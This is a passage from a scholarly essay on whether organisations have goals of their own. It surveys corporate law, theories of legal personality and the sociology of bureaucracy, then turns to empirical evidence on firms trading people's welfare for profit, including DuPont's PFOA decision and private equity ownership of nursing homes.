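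Lawyers still argue over how much Marshall meant by "artificial being". Lamoreaux and Novak take the phrase to state the basic rule of American law until well into the twentieth century, which was that corporations had limited rights and never the full set that human beings have. O'Kelley, who once relied on the same two sentences, now thinks they are misleading when read apart from the rest of the opinion. He reads Marshall as presuming that a corporation has the constitutional rights of a natural person unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. Marshall's comparison with the tutor gives this reading some support, but his statement that a corporation has only what its charter confers is hard to reconcile with it. The case itself decided only that a charter was a contract. Its practical effect was also smaller than its rhetoric suggested, because states began to reserve the right to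 amend charters when granting them, as Justice Joseph Story had said in a concurring opinion that they could.

### Any lawful business

The purpose clause lost its specific content mainly because of a campaign against corruption. Legislators granted valuable charters one by one, and well-connected applicants got monopolies while their rivals got nothing. States responded with general incorporation laws, which let anyone who met standard conditions form a company without a special act. *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause* finds the phrase "any other lawful business" in a Connecticut statute of 1837, at the end of a list that began with manufacturing and mining. By 1875 most general incorporation laws allowed any lawful business, with exceptions such as banks and railways.

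Companies also pushed for broader purposes. The Pennsylvania Railroad's charter confined it to rail transport inside one state. After years of lobbying, it got the legislature to charter a holding company with general business purposes, which it used to buy lines elsewhere. Shareholders had also changed. Early investors in a turnpike were often local farmers and merchants who wanted to use the road, so they cared strongly whether the company stuck to roads. Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler, whom the same article quotes, point out that an investor who wants only a profit has much less reason to care exactly which business produces it.

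Meanwhile, courts came to dislike the ultra vires rule, which let a company escape a bad contract by arguing that it had lacked the power to make it. Cox and Hazen, in *The Scope Of The Authorized Business And Duties To Other Constituencies*, attribute the rule's decline partly to this unfairness and partly to the fading idea that the state grants a corporation its powers. Today Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, requires a statement of purpose but accepts "any lawful act or activity" as sufficient. An act is no longer invalid because it exceeds the company's powers, though shareholders can still ask a court to stop it. According to FindLaw's *Effect of lack of corporate capacity or power; ultra vires*, the company can also sue the officers responsible, and the Attorney General can seek to dissolve the company. Britain went further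 in 2006. According to the official *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006), a company's objects no longer affect what it can do unless it chooses to restrict them, which charities must still do.

Delaware still forbids directors to choose to break the law, even if they think it would be profitable. But a company that obeys the law can now change from ice cream to insurance without outside approval. The charter that Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, files with the state allows any lawful activity. Its aims of meeting human needs and ending injustice are outside the charter, in a separate mission statement. The nineteenth-century reformers removed a source of favouritism, but they also removed the one place where outsiders could look up a binding statement of a company's purpose.

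### Fictions, grants and real persons

Lawyers had several theories of what a corporation is, and each seems at first to imply something about how far the state may control it. Chesterman (2026) sets out the main ones in *From Slaves to Synths?*, a chapter on whether the law should treat AI systems as persons. On the aggregate theory, a company is just a number of people who have agreed to act as one. On the fiction theory, the law treats it as a person although it is not one. On the concession theory, its powers come from the state, which can therefore set their terms. On the real-entity theory, an organised group has interests and an identity of its own before the law recognises it.

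The German jurist Otto von Gierke was the main advocate of the view that corporate bodies are real entities. F. W. Maitland, the English legal historian who introduced him to British readers, summarised his view as being that a corporate body is a living organism with "a will of its own". Maitland leaned towards this view. He thought that the state and the corporation looked like two species of one genus, permanently organised groups to which people attribute acts and intentions, and he suspected that a state's claim to a real will was weak if no other group could have one. But he also noticed how much English clubs, churches and unincorporated societies had achieved without being legal persons, by having trustees hold their property.

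The American philosopher John Dewey (1926), in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, thought the dispute rested on both sides' mistaken assumption that a thing must have some inner nature, usually a will, before it can be a legal person. He proposed to define a legal person by consequences instead. A tree behaves the same whether or not a court gives it rights, but a company or a human being acts differently depending on its rights and duties. For legal purposes, he thought, this difference is enough, and "person" can mean whatever the law makes it mean.

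His evidence was historical. Pope Innocent IV, who promoted the fiction theory in the thirteenth century, used it to explain that the Church could not excommunicate a cathedral chapter because the chapter had no body or soul. The Pope could still excommunicate every member. The same theory helped to shield modern companies, because thousands of changing shareholders are hard to pursue, and a company that owns property as a person can plead that it is only a fiction when somebody accuses it of a wrong. National states first used the concession theory against guilds and religious bodies, but the theory also allows a state to concede very broad powers.

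People had used the real-entity theory both for and against trade unions. Some called unions real persons to give them dignity and independence from the state. Others did so to make them pay, as the House of Lords did in 1901 when it let the Taff Vale railway sue a union for the cost of a strike. Dewey concluded that each theory had served opposite ends, and that disputes about what groups may do should be settled by considering the particular rights and burdens at issue.

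Dewey's argument is persuasive about law, but he did not deny that groups act in ways their members would not act separately. He quoted the jurist A. V. Dicey saying that they do, answered "Assuredly", and asked why this should settle anything about legal personality. As with GM, a company's legal personality leaves open whether it is an agent, and none of the theories can predict what a company chartered for "any lawful act" will do.

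### Owners who do not control

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means cast doubt on the usual view that a corporation would do what its owners wanted. They tried to find out who could choose the board of directors at each of the 200 largest American corporations outside banking. At the start of 1930, these companies together held about half of all corporate wealth outside banking.

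Their results, by number of companies and by share of the 200 companies' combined wealth, were roughly these:

| Who controlled the company | Companies | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of all or most of the shares | 11% | 6% |
| Holders of a large minority of the shares | 23% | 14% |
| People using a legal device, such as a chain of holding companies | 21% | 22% |
| The managers | 44% | 58% |

The remaining companies were in receivership. The telephone company AT&T had more than half a million shareholders, and the largest held less than one per cent of the shares. No shareholder could outvote the managers, and the managers ran the process for collecting everyone else's votes, so in effect the board chose its own successors.

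The legal devices let someone control a company with a small investment. A person who owns just over half of company A, which owns just over half of B, which owns just over half of C, controls C but has paid for only about an eighth of it. Berle and Means reported that the Van Sweringen brothers of Cleveland controlled eight major railways, with more than two billion dollars of assets, through an investment of less than twenty million.

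The figure for management control is less certain than it looks, because Berle and Means often presumed that a company had no large shareholder when they could not find one. Families can hold shares through trusts and nominees, which keeps their own names off the list of shareholders. In 1974 the sociologist Maurice Zeitlin re-examined the classification and found that Berle and Means had firm evidence of management control for only about 22 per cent of the companies. Even by that lower figure, dozens of very large companies had no owner in charge.

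A bigger limitation is that the study measured who *could* direct a company, not what they did with that power. Berle and Means feared that managers would enrich themselves at the company's expense, but data on shareholdings cannot show whether they did. Managers whom no shareholder controls may still run a company as its shareholders would wish. Berle and Means end the book by hoping that managers might become neutral administrators who divide a company's income among groups in the community according to public policy, though nothing in their data made this likely. The data do imply that putting shareholders formally in charge is not enough to make a company pursue their aims, let alone anyone else's.

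### Weber's machine

The German sociologist Max Weber had already described the kind of organisation that would carry out managers' decisions. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he listed the features of a modern bureaucracy, by which he meant companies as much as governments. Each office has a fixed area of responsibility and a place in a hierarchy. Officials work full time, qualify by training, apply general rules and keep written files. They are supposed to act without hatred or affection towards the people they deal with. Weber thought that such an organisation outperforms older ones as a machine outperforms handwork, and he described the official as a cog in a mechanism that somebody else starts and stops.

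Weber gave conflicting answers to whether a bureaucracy is a tool or an agent. He thought it would work for anybody who got control of it, so an occupying army needs to replace only the top officials, and the rest will go on collecting taxes for the new ruler. But he also thought a political master was an amateur compared with his officials, who know the files and like to keep what they know secret. Weber's example was Frederick the Great, whose orders to abolish serfdom in Prussia came to nothing because, Weber wrote, his officials treated them as the passing ideas of a dilettante.

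The Prussian case doesn't quite show that a bureaucracy can have aims of its own. Many officials came from the landowning nobility, which lived off the serfs, and Frederick needed the same nobles to officer his army. He may not have pressed very hard, and the officials who ignored him may have been defending their families' estates rather than any aim of the bureaucracy itself. Weber offered a model, which he called an "ideal type", that exaggerates certain features to make them clear. It explains why an organisation can keep acting steadily while its people change, but not what it will end up doing. His younger colleague Robert Michels had a much gloomier theory about that.

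### Michels and the German Social Democrats

Michels published his study of political parties in 1911. He concentrated on the German Social Democratic Party (SPD), then the largest socialist party in the world, of which he had been a member. He chose socialist parties because they were the hardest cases for his argument. They were founded to abolish the rule of the few, so if even they came to be ruled by a few, he thought, any large organisation would.

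In his account, hundreds of thousands of members cannot meet and decide things, so they elect delegates. The work takes skill and time, so the delegates become full-time officials, who then control the party's newspapers, money and congress agendas. Most members are too busy to follow what happens and feel grateful to the people who handle it. The officials change as well. A metalworker who has become an editor does not want to go back to the factory, and his salary depends on the party's survival.

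Michels argued last that preserving the organisation, originally a means, had become the party's aim. Bismarck had outlawed most of the party's activities from 1878 to 1890. By 1911 it owned presses and buildings and employed thousands of people, and a serious attempt at revolution would have put all this at risk. In his account, the leaders therefore kept using revolutionary language but avoided revolution. He summed up the first part of his argument in a famous phrase, "Who says organization, says oligarchy", and called this an iron law.

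In August 1914, three years later, the party's members of parliament voted 78 to 14 among themselves to support war loans, then gave the Kaiser their united support in public, though the party had denounced militarism for decades. The vote seemed to confirm Michels's theory, but it fits several others equally well. Fear for the organisation was certainly one motive, but many deputies also believed that Russia was about to invade, and much of the membership shared the patriotic mood.

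His evidence about the years before the war has a similar problem. Michels was disappointed with the party because he wanted a revolution, but many of the workers who voted for it probably wanted shorter hours and equal voting rights in Prussia. If so, cautious leaders were representing their voters quite faithfully, and the displaced goal was mostly the one in the party programme.

The iron law also combines two claims, and each has a good counterexample. The first claim is that a few people always end up in control. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, examines an American printers' union, the International Typographical Union, in which two parties had competed for office for half a century. Sitting presidents lost elections, members regularly voted down their leaders' proposals, and defeated officers went back to the print shop. The book attributes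 this partly to pay, since printers earned nearly as much as their officers and losing office was no disaster. Printers also worked odd hours and spent their free time in each other's clubs, where opposition could organise without the leadership's help. Lipset and his colleagues thought such conditions were rare and agreed with Michels about most unions. Still, the exception shows that oligarchy is not inevitable, and the explanation for it suggests what a designer might copy.

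Michels also claims that the few who lead an organisation will give up its original aim to keep it safe. The Bolsheviks are the obvious objection. Lenin's party was more tightly controlled from the top than the SPD ever was, yet in October 1917 its leaders risked the whole organisation on an armed seizure of power. Oligarchy did not make the leaders cautious, but it left the party's course to whatever a small group wanted, which turned out to be terrible in other ways.

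### How a rule becomes a goal

Michels explained displaced goals by the interests of leaders. In "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality" (1940), the American sociologist Robert Merton showed how the same thing can happen among clerks with no power and no bad motive. In his account, a bureaucracy needs reliable staff, so it trains people to follow rules strictly and rewards them with promotion by seniority and a pension. Over the years, they come to value the rules for themselves. Their habits make the office efficient in ordinary cases, but when a case arises that a rule was not written for, they apply the rule anyway and defeat its purpose.

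Merton illustrated this with the case of Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. The naturalisation office ruled that his trip to Antarctica had broken his residence, although he had gone as a valued member of an American expedition, on a ship under the American flag, to a base named Little America.

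Merton took the story from a newspaper and did not claim that it proved anything. It shows that the mechanism can operate, but not how often. One can also defend the clerk. An official who bends the rule for a famous aviator may also bend it for a cousin or a bribe, and applicants who are not famous benefit when an office makes no exceptions. Some of what looks like displacement comes from treating people alike.

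Better evidence came from Peter Blau, who spent months watching a public employment agency for *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955). When supervisors counted the interviews each official held, the officials hurried jobseekers through. When supervisors began to count successful placements instead, some officials hid notices of vacancies from their colleagues so that they could make the placements themselves. The officials still approved of the agency's aim of finding people work, but whether they got a good report depended on the count. Blau also found groups of officials who had agreed not to compete and who filled more of their vacancies as a result, so the design of a job can make displacement better or worse.

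### A charity that achieved its aim

An organisation that is only a means to an aim should close once that aim is achieved, so achieving it is an unusually clean test of whether the organisation is only a means. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938, raised money through its March of Dimes campaign to care for polio patients and pay for research. That research led to Jonas Salk's vaccine. In April 1955 scientists announced that the vaccine worked, and cases in the United States soon fell steeply.

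David Sills, a sociologist at Columbia University, was studying the Foundation's volunteers at the time, and in *The Volunteers* (1957) he argued that the Foundation would probably find a new purpose. Many volunteers already saw it as more than a campaign against one disease. They valued the work and the company, and they were proud to have shown that ordinary people's small gifts could pay for serious science. In 1958 the Foundation announced that it would turn to birth defects and arthritis. It is now called the March of Dimes and works on the health of mothers and babies.

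So an organisation can outlive its goal, and lower-ranking members can want this as much as salaried staff do. Sills deserves some credit for having said so in advance. But the case does not show that the Foundation had come to care only about itself. If it had wanted only to survive, it could have picked any popular cause, but it picked another childhood affliction that its doctors and fund-raisers knew how to work on. The new aim gave people's welfare as much weight as the old one had. Because the choice served both the organisation's survival and its purpose, this case alone cannot show which of them explains it.

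Some organisations dissolve once their aim seems to have been met. After the Civil War, the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison proposed dissolving the American Anti-Slavery Society because slavery was over. The members refused because freed people still could not vote. They dissolved it in 1870, after the Fifteenth Amendment had forbidden states to deny the vote on account of race. In hindsight they may have acted too early, as Southern states spent the following decades taking the vote away from Black citizens.

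### Goals as bargains

Richard Cyert and James March, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, wrote in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that individual people have goals and collectivities do not. The earlier writers had all supposed that an organisation starts with a goal, which somebody then replaces. Cyert and March described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers, customers and others who want different things from it. Its so-called goals are the terms on which they agree to stay. Workers want steady production, sales staff want ample inventory and shareholders want a return, and the bargain sets a target for each.

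Such targets can conflict, and Cyert and March described how firms cope. Each department looks after its own target. The firm deals with one problem at a time, usually the most pressing, so nobody has to weigh all the targets together. It sets targets that are good enough rather than the best possible, which their colleague Herbert Simon had named "satisficing". It searches for something better only when it misses a target, and it looks first close to the problem.

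The level that counts as good enough moves with experience. Cyert and March wrote it as

*G*ₜ = *a*₁*G*ₜ₋₁ + *a*₂*E*ₜ₋₁ + *a*₃*C*ₜ₋₁

where *G*ₜ is this year's target, *G*ₜ₋₁ is last year's, *E*ₜ₋₁ is what the firm actually achieved last year, *C*ₜ₋₁ is what comparable firms achieved, and the three weights add up to one. (This *G* is a single target, unlike the *G* used earlier for all of an organisation's other aims.) Suppose a firm aimed for 10 per cent growth, managed 6, and saw its rivals manage 5. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 its new target is 5 + 1.8 + 1, or 7.8 per cent. After a few bad years it will be content with much less than it once wanted.

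The most striking test in Cyert and March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) was a computer model of how one department of a large store set its prices. For ordinary goods, the buyer divided the cost by 0.6 and moved the answer to the nearest figure ending in 95 cents, so an item costing $6 was priced at $9.95. On a fresh sample of 197 items, the model got 188 prices right to the penny. This is strong evidence that the department set those prices by routine rather than by calculating the most profitable price each time. But it comes from one department of one store, and it is little evidence that a firm is a coalition of people with different goals, since a single owner too busy to think about each shirt might use the same rule. Economists have also replied that competition can drive out firms with bad rules, so the surviving rules end up close to what a calculating firm would have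 chosen.

If Cyert and March are right, it is harder to say what a firm's goals are, but I disagree that "collectivities do not have goals". A target that the members have settled by bargaining, and that then directs what the firm searches for and when it stops, plays the role of a motivational state in List's definition, though it is less tidy than a single number to maximise. The theory also predicts that a firm that is beating its targets has slack, meaning resources beyond what it needs to keep the coalition together, which it can spend on safer products or nicer offices. In a bad year the slack disappears. How well such a firm treats people with little bargaining power may therefore depend less on its values than on how well it has been doing.

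### Wiener's machines of flesh and blood

Before Cyert and March used a computer to imitate a shop's buyer, the mathematician Norbert Wiener had made a more general comparison between organisations and computing machines. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), written for the general public, he warned that a machine that can learn and decide will not necessarily decide as people would have done, or as they would accept. He retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father uses a magic charm to wish for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. The charm grants exactly what he asked for, regardless of what he left out.

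Wiener then extended the warning to organisations. He wrote that when an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little that the raw material is human. He called bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood", and said that they too would give the right answers only to those who asked the right questions.

A Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed Wiener's earlier book in *Le Monde* in 1948. He imagined a governing machine that would predict and steer whole populations, and that would make Hobbes's Leviathan look like a pleasant joke. Wiener quoted the review at length, but he was less afraid of the machine itself than of a few people using such machines to increase their control over everyone else, or of political leaders governing by techniques as narrow and indifferent to human beings as if a machine had devised them.

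Wiener offered no case studies, and his comparison leaves out much of what the sociologists had found. Staff can notice that an order is mad and delay carrying it out, as Frederick's officials did for worse reasons, while the monkey's paw cannot. Staff also have wants of their own, which is why Michels's officials protected their salaries and Sills's volunteers chose a new disease to fight. An organisation is therefore more likely than a machine to drift from the goal it was given, but also more likely to include someone who objects to the result.

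## Whether firms pursue profit at the expense of people (1919 to the present)

A company chartered for "any lawful act" may pursue almost anything, but economists usually assume that it maximises profit, which is *G* in the notation *U* = *G* + *wW*. Critics of big business often add that *w*, the weight the firm gives to other people's welfare, is zero. These claims need separate tests, because a firm can be indifferent to people and still be bad at making money.

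### What the law asks of directors

Lawyers who hold that companies must put profit first usually cite a dispute over Henry Ford's dividends. Ford's company grew richer even as it cut the price of its cars, and from 1913 to 1915 it paid at least $10 million a year in special dividends. According to Quimbee's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, Ford, the company's president and majority shareholder, announced in 1916 that he would end these dividends and put future profits back into the business, partly to make cars cheaper. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares and had their own car company to finance, sued for dividends.

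Ford told the court that the company had made too much money and that he wanted to spread the benefits to workers and buyers. He could have said that cheaper cars would bring in more profit later. Kawaguchi, writing on the historical sources for the case, quotes a law professor who ranks Ford's statements "among the worst testimony given by any corporate defendant". In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and ordered the company to pay out about $19 million.

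That sentence became the standard statement of shareholder primacy, the doctrine that directors must run a company for its shareholders' benefit. But the same judges let Ford go ahead with his new plant, because they did not consider themselves business experts. Jalopnik reports that the law professor Lynn Stout regarded the sentence as an off-hand remark, and Kawaguchi notes that lawyers still debate the purpose of a corporation.

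Later cases suggest that the doctrine mostly restricts what directors can admit to. In 1968 an Illinois court heard a shareholder's complaint that the owner of the Chicago Cubs would not install floodlights for night games. The shareholder alleged that the owner was putting the neighbourhood and the traditions of baseball ahead of profit. The court refused to intervene because it could imagine a business reason for the decision, such as keeping the area around the ballpark pleasant for customers. In 2010, however, a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence at the advertising site Craigslist, whose two controlling shareholders had said openly that they were not trying to maximise its value.

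So a board that wants to fix a dangerous product at its shareholders' expense can nearly always do so, provided it cites the risk of lawsuits or damage to the company's reputation. If companies put profit ahead of people, the main cause must be something other than the law on directors' duties.

### Survival without foresight

Competition is the obvious candidate for what pushes firms towards profit, and the economist Armen Alchian explained how it could do so even when managers don't know which choices will be profitable. Alchian (1950) first argued that managers cannot use "maximise profit" as a guide when the future is uncertain. Each option has a range of possible profits, and the ranges overlap. A manager can prefer one range to another, but no range is the maximum.

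Firms adopt different methods, whether through calculation, habit, imitation or luck. Those that take in more than they spend survive and can expand, while those that keep losing money close. "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success", Alchian wrote in a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023). Other firms copy the survivors, usually imperfectly, and some of their mistakes turn out to be improvements. Eventually most of the remaining firms have methods that suit the conditions.

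Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road has petrol can predict where travellers will still be driving the next day, even though none of them chose that road for its petrol. In the same way, an economist can predict that the firms that survive a rise in wages will be those that use less labour, even if no manager worked that out. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory by Armen Alchian*, he suggested that economists stop describing firms as profit maximisers.

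If Alchian is right, an industry can look full of profit maximisers even when few of its firms have profit as a goal in List's sense. Selection depends on firms' results, whatever their motives. A bakery that pays for its workers' medical care will survive as long as it covers its costs, and may do very well if healthy bakers work harder. It is in danger only when the care costs more than it brings in and rivals that don't pay for it can sell bread for less.

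Sidney Winter, another economist, objected in 1964 that natural selection needs heredity. A firm that does something profitable by chance may not repeat it, and if the managers don't know why it worked, nobody can copy it reliably. Selection can only act on something that persists, such as a routine. Selection also requires profitable firms to grow at the expense of the others, which doesn't happen if their owners spend the profits instead of reinvesting them. And where competition is weak, badly run firms can last for decades.

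Even when the conditions that selection needs persist, it can be very slow. Suppose firms with the most profitable routine start with a tenth of an industry's sales. If their sales grow 2 per cent a year faster than the rest, they will need about 220 years to reach nine-tenths. At 10 per cent a year faster, they will need 46 years, by which time customers and technology will probably have changed enough to make a different routine the most profitable. Selection is therefore much better at removing firms that lose money every year than at removing firms that are profitable but make less than they could.

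### Shareholders' servants, empire builders or bundles of contracts

Selection may leave managers some freedom, and in a 1970 essay in the *New York Times Magazine*, Milton Friedman advised them on how to use it. The essay is often read instead as a description of companies that care only about profit. Friedman argued that an executive is the shareholders' employee and should make as much money for them as he can within the law and ordinary ethical custom, without deception or fraud. An executive who spends company money on a social aim of his own, he argued, is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or workers and deciding how to use the proceeds, though nobody elected him. The argument only makes sense if executives have a choice.

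Friedman left governments to deal with the harm companies do to outsiders. This division of labour is sensible when the rules are good and the people who make them know what companies know, but it works badly when companies help to write the rules or withhold information from regulators.

In *The New Industrial State* (1967), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that large companies no longer tried to maximise profit. Berle and Means had found that many of them had no controlling owner. In his view, power had passed to the engineers, planners and managers whose knowledge was needed for each decision, a group he called the technostructure. Its members did not receive the profits, so they wanted only enough profit to keep shareholders and bankers from interfering. Beyond that they wanted growth, which brought them promotions and security. He also thought that big firms used advertising to shape what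 their customers wanted.

Galbraith's theory described the companies of the 1960s better than those of later decades. In the 1980s investors bought companies whose managers had expanded them for the sake of growth, replaced the managers, and often sold off the pieces. Boards also began to pay executives largely in shares and options, so executives gained directly when the share price rose. How far a company pursues profit thus depends partly on arrangements that people can change, such as how executives are paid.

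In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling described a firm as a legal fiction that links contracts among managers, investors, workers, suppliers and customers. They argued that asking what a firm wants is as misleading as asking what the wheat market wants. Individuals have goals, and the firm's actions result from their bargains. For example, an owner-manager who holds all the shares pays the full cost of a $1,000 office carpet. If he sells 90 per cent of the shares, the same carpet costs him only $100, so he will want a better one. Investors expect this, so they pay less for the shares or spend money on monitoring him.

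This explains a good deal about carpets, but the comparison with wheat goes too far. Nobody in a wheat market has the authority to set a price for everyone else, whereas a company's board and executives can choose among three options, and thousands of employees then act on the decision, including those who thought it was wrong. As with Cyert and March's coalition, bargaining can explain where a company's goal came from, but that doesn't show that the company has no goal.

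### When profit serves people

A baker who cares only about money will still sell good bread if the town has several bakeries and customers can tell when a loaf is stale, because he loses a sale each time he disappoints someone. If his is the only bakery for miles, he can charge more and bake less carefully. If he stretches the flour with something that looks harmless but makes people ill ten years later, his customers won't know to go elsewhere. If smoke from his oven bothers people who buy their bread in another town, he loses nothing by ignoring them, unless a court or a tax makes him pay.

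Economists have a simple model of the last two cases. Suppose that preventing some harm costs the firm *c*. If it does nothing, there is a probability *p* that somebody finds out, in which case the firm pays legal damages *L* and loses business worth *R* because its reputation suffers. A firm interested only in profit prevents the harm when

*c* < *p*(*L* + *R*)

The harm itself, *H*, doesn't appear. The people at risk would want the firm to act whenever *c* < *H*, but the firm will reliably do what they want only if its expected penalty is about as large as the harm. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, estimate the quantities in this model for a decision the chemical company DuPont made in 1984.

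### When polluting pays

From 1951 DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. Lawsuits later uncovered thousands of internal documents, from which Shapira and Zingales reconstructed what the company knew. By the end of the 1970s DuPont's scientists knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down and built up in the body. In 1981, after a supplier had found eye and nostril defects in exposed rats, DuPont monitored the babies of seven workers who had handled PFOA while pregnant. Two of the babies had eye and nostril defects. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or nearby residents.

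In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from homes and public fountains around the plant, and tests found PFOA in it. That May the heads of nine business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it and install equipment to cut emissions, or keep using it and do nothing about emissions. The medical and legal departments preferred to stop. The executives chose to do nothing about emissions, and the company later more than doubled production.

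Shapira and Zingales estimate what was at stake, in 1984 dollars:

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profits from using PFOA | $1.1 billion |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 people living nearby | $369 million |
| Legal penalties that DuPont later paid | about $100 million |
| Building and running an incinerator for the waste | $18.8 million |

The incinerator was clearly worth building for the public. It would have cost about a twentieth of the estimated harm, and that estimate leaves out environmental damage and every disease except the six that an independent science panel linked to PFOA in 2012. The benefit to shareholders was much less clear. DuPont paid more than $1.1 billion in penalties and settlements, but most of it in 2017. At the time of the decision, the company could earn nearly 10 per cent a year on safe government debt, so it had little reason to worry about a bill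 33 years away. Managers who foresaw the penalties exactly would have expected the incinerator to save money only if they put the chance of being caught above 19 per cent.

In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered a partial amnesty to companies that had failed to report chemical risks. Companies then submitted 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years. The law that required these reports relied on companies to report on themselves, and it exempted chemicals already in use when it took effect in 1976. DuPont had helped to shape that law, and Friedman's division of labour does not cover such cases.

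The exact threshold depends heavily on the interest rate. At 5 per cent, the same penalties would have been worth about $300 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have looked worthwhile even at fairly low odds of being caught. The sum also leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation, though Shapira and Zingales argue that this was small because the executives of 1984 had retired or died by the time the news came out.

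It is harder to tell from the case what DuPont's goals were. If the managers had known the full harm, and the incinerator would have prevented it, a company that valued its neighbours' losses at more than about five cents on the dollar (a *w* above about 0.05) would have built it, even if certain never to be caught. But the memo of the meeting records a consensus that PFOA posed no health hazard at low levels of exposure, and Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that senior managers consciously decided to harm anyone. As at GM, a convenient false belief may partly explain the decision. Still, DuPont had strict exposure limits for its own workers in 1984, and the memo did not discuss any for the people drinking the water.

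Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it was a respected company with an unusually good environmental reputation, so if deterrence failed there, it could fail elsewhere. One case isn't enough to tell how often deterrence fails. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, use data on the plants of 6,953 parent companies. A parent company usually doesn't have to pay the debts of a subsidiary that goes bankrupt. But until 1998, some American appeals courts made parents pay to clean up toxic sites if they had been able to control the subsidiary. The Supreme Court then ruled, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the site itself.

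The ruling changed little in regions where courts had already taken the narrower view, so Akey and Appel compared plants there with plants in regions where parent companies had just gained protection. They made these comparisons among plants with the same parent and among plants that used the same chemicals. Over the next five years, the newly protected plants put 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground than the others and made 15 to 17 per cent fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution. Their output and employment did not change measurably, so the extra pollution did not come from higher production.

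This is good evidence that *p*(*L* + *R*) affects what companies do, as the model predicts. It also suggests that many companies did not respond much, since the increase came mainly from subsidiaries in weak financial health and from parent companies that were close to distress or already had environmental debts. This pattern fits Cyert and March's idea that firms spend slack on other people and cut back when it runs out. The increase was also larger where executives' pay rewarded risk. Akey and Appel measured pounds of chemicals, so illness did not necessarily rise by the same proportion.

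Pressure from owners can also lead firms to do less harm. Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma (2019), in *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing*, found that companies targeted by environmentally minded investors cut their toxic releases by spending more on prevention, without reducing production. Air quality within a mile of their plants improved. Shareholders can want cleaner air as well as money, and companies can act on both aims.

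### Patients who cannot shop around

Nursing homes are harder for customers to discipline than bakers are. Many patients are frail or confused, they tend to go to the nearest home, and in the United States the government pays about three-quarters of the bill. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when nursing homes are taken over by private equity firms, which buy companies, often with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. They compared these homes with other for-profit homes, so the study tests stronger profit incentives against weaker ones.

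The data covered 4.2 million Medicare patients on short stays and about 12,400 homes, of which private equity firms bought 1,674 between 2000 and 2017. After a purchase, the death rate during a stay or in the following 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points compared with other homes, or about 2 per cent of the average rate. But the homes also began taking healthier patients, which would partly hide any harm.

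To get round this, Gupta and colleagues used distance. Whether the nearest home belongs to a private equity firm has little to do with how ill a patient is, but it strongly affects where she goes. This let them estimate the effect on patients who went to a private-equity home because it was close. These patients' chance of dying rose by about 2 percentage points, or 11 per cent of the average. Applying that increase to every stay in such homes over twelve years implies about 22,500 extra deaths.

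The larger estimate, 11 per cent rather than 2, applies most directly to patients who take the nearest bed, and they may be the least able to look for a better one. However, a further analysis suggested a similar average for all patients in these homes. The distance method cannot fully rule out that private equity firms picked homes that were about to get worse anyway, but death rates in those homes were not rising before the sale.

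The changes inside the homes make the result more believable. Nursing assistants, who help patients to move, wash and use the toilet, worked 3 per cent fewer hours per patient. The homes employed more registered nurses, who do more medical work. Deaths rose proportionately more among lower-risk patients, who may depend more on everyday help than on medical skill. The homes' interest payments more than tripled, but their reported net income did not change.

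Other studies of nursing homes have found somewhat different results. Huang and Bowblis, whom Gupta and colleagues cite, found little decline in quality after purchases in Ohio, though they did not look at deaths. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that private equity owners increased nursing hours at homes with plenty of competition and reduced them at homes without it, much as the bakery example would suggest. The evidence is still limited. For *Care or Profit?*, Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues (2025) searched five databases for studies of private equity in American nursing homes and found only 12 that met their criteria.

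A newer study of hospitals points in the same direction. Sneha Kannan and colleagues compared 49 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 293 similar ones, according to HealthDay's *Drop in Hospital Salaries, Staffing Reported After Private Equity Acquisitions* (2025). The purchased hospitals cut spending on emergency and intensive-care staff by 16 to 18 per cent, and deaths in their emergency departments rose by seven per 10,000 visits, or 13 per cent, compared with the others, according to the American College of Emergency Physicians' *New analyses highlight gaps and emerging risks of health care consolidation*. Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports no significant difference in intensive-care deaths. But the purchased hospitals transferred more of their sickest patients elsewhere, so those figures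 are hard to interpret.

Removing the profit motive does not guarantee better care. In an Australian study of care homes, *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality* (2026), residents of both for-profit and not-for-profit homes were more likely to go to hospital than residents of government homes. In some regions, residents of both for-profit and government homes were more likely to die than residents of not-for-profit homes. The study did not examine staffing, which the American buyers had cut.

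### Money left in the till

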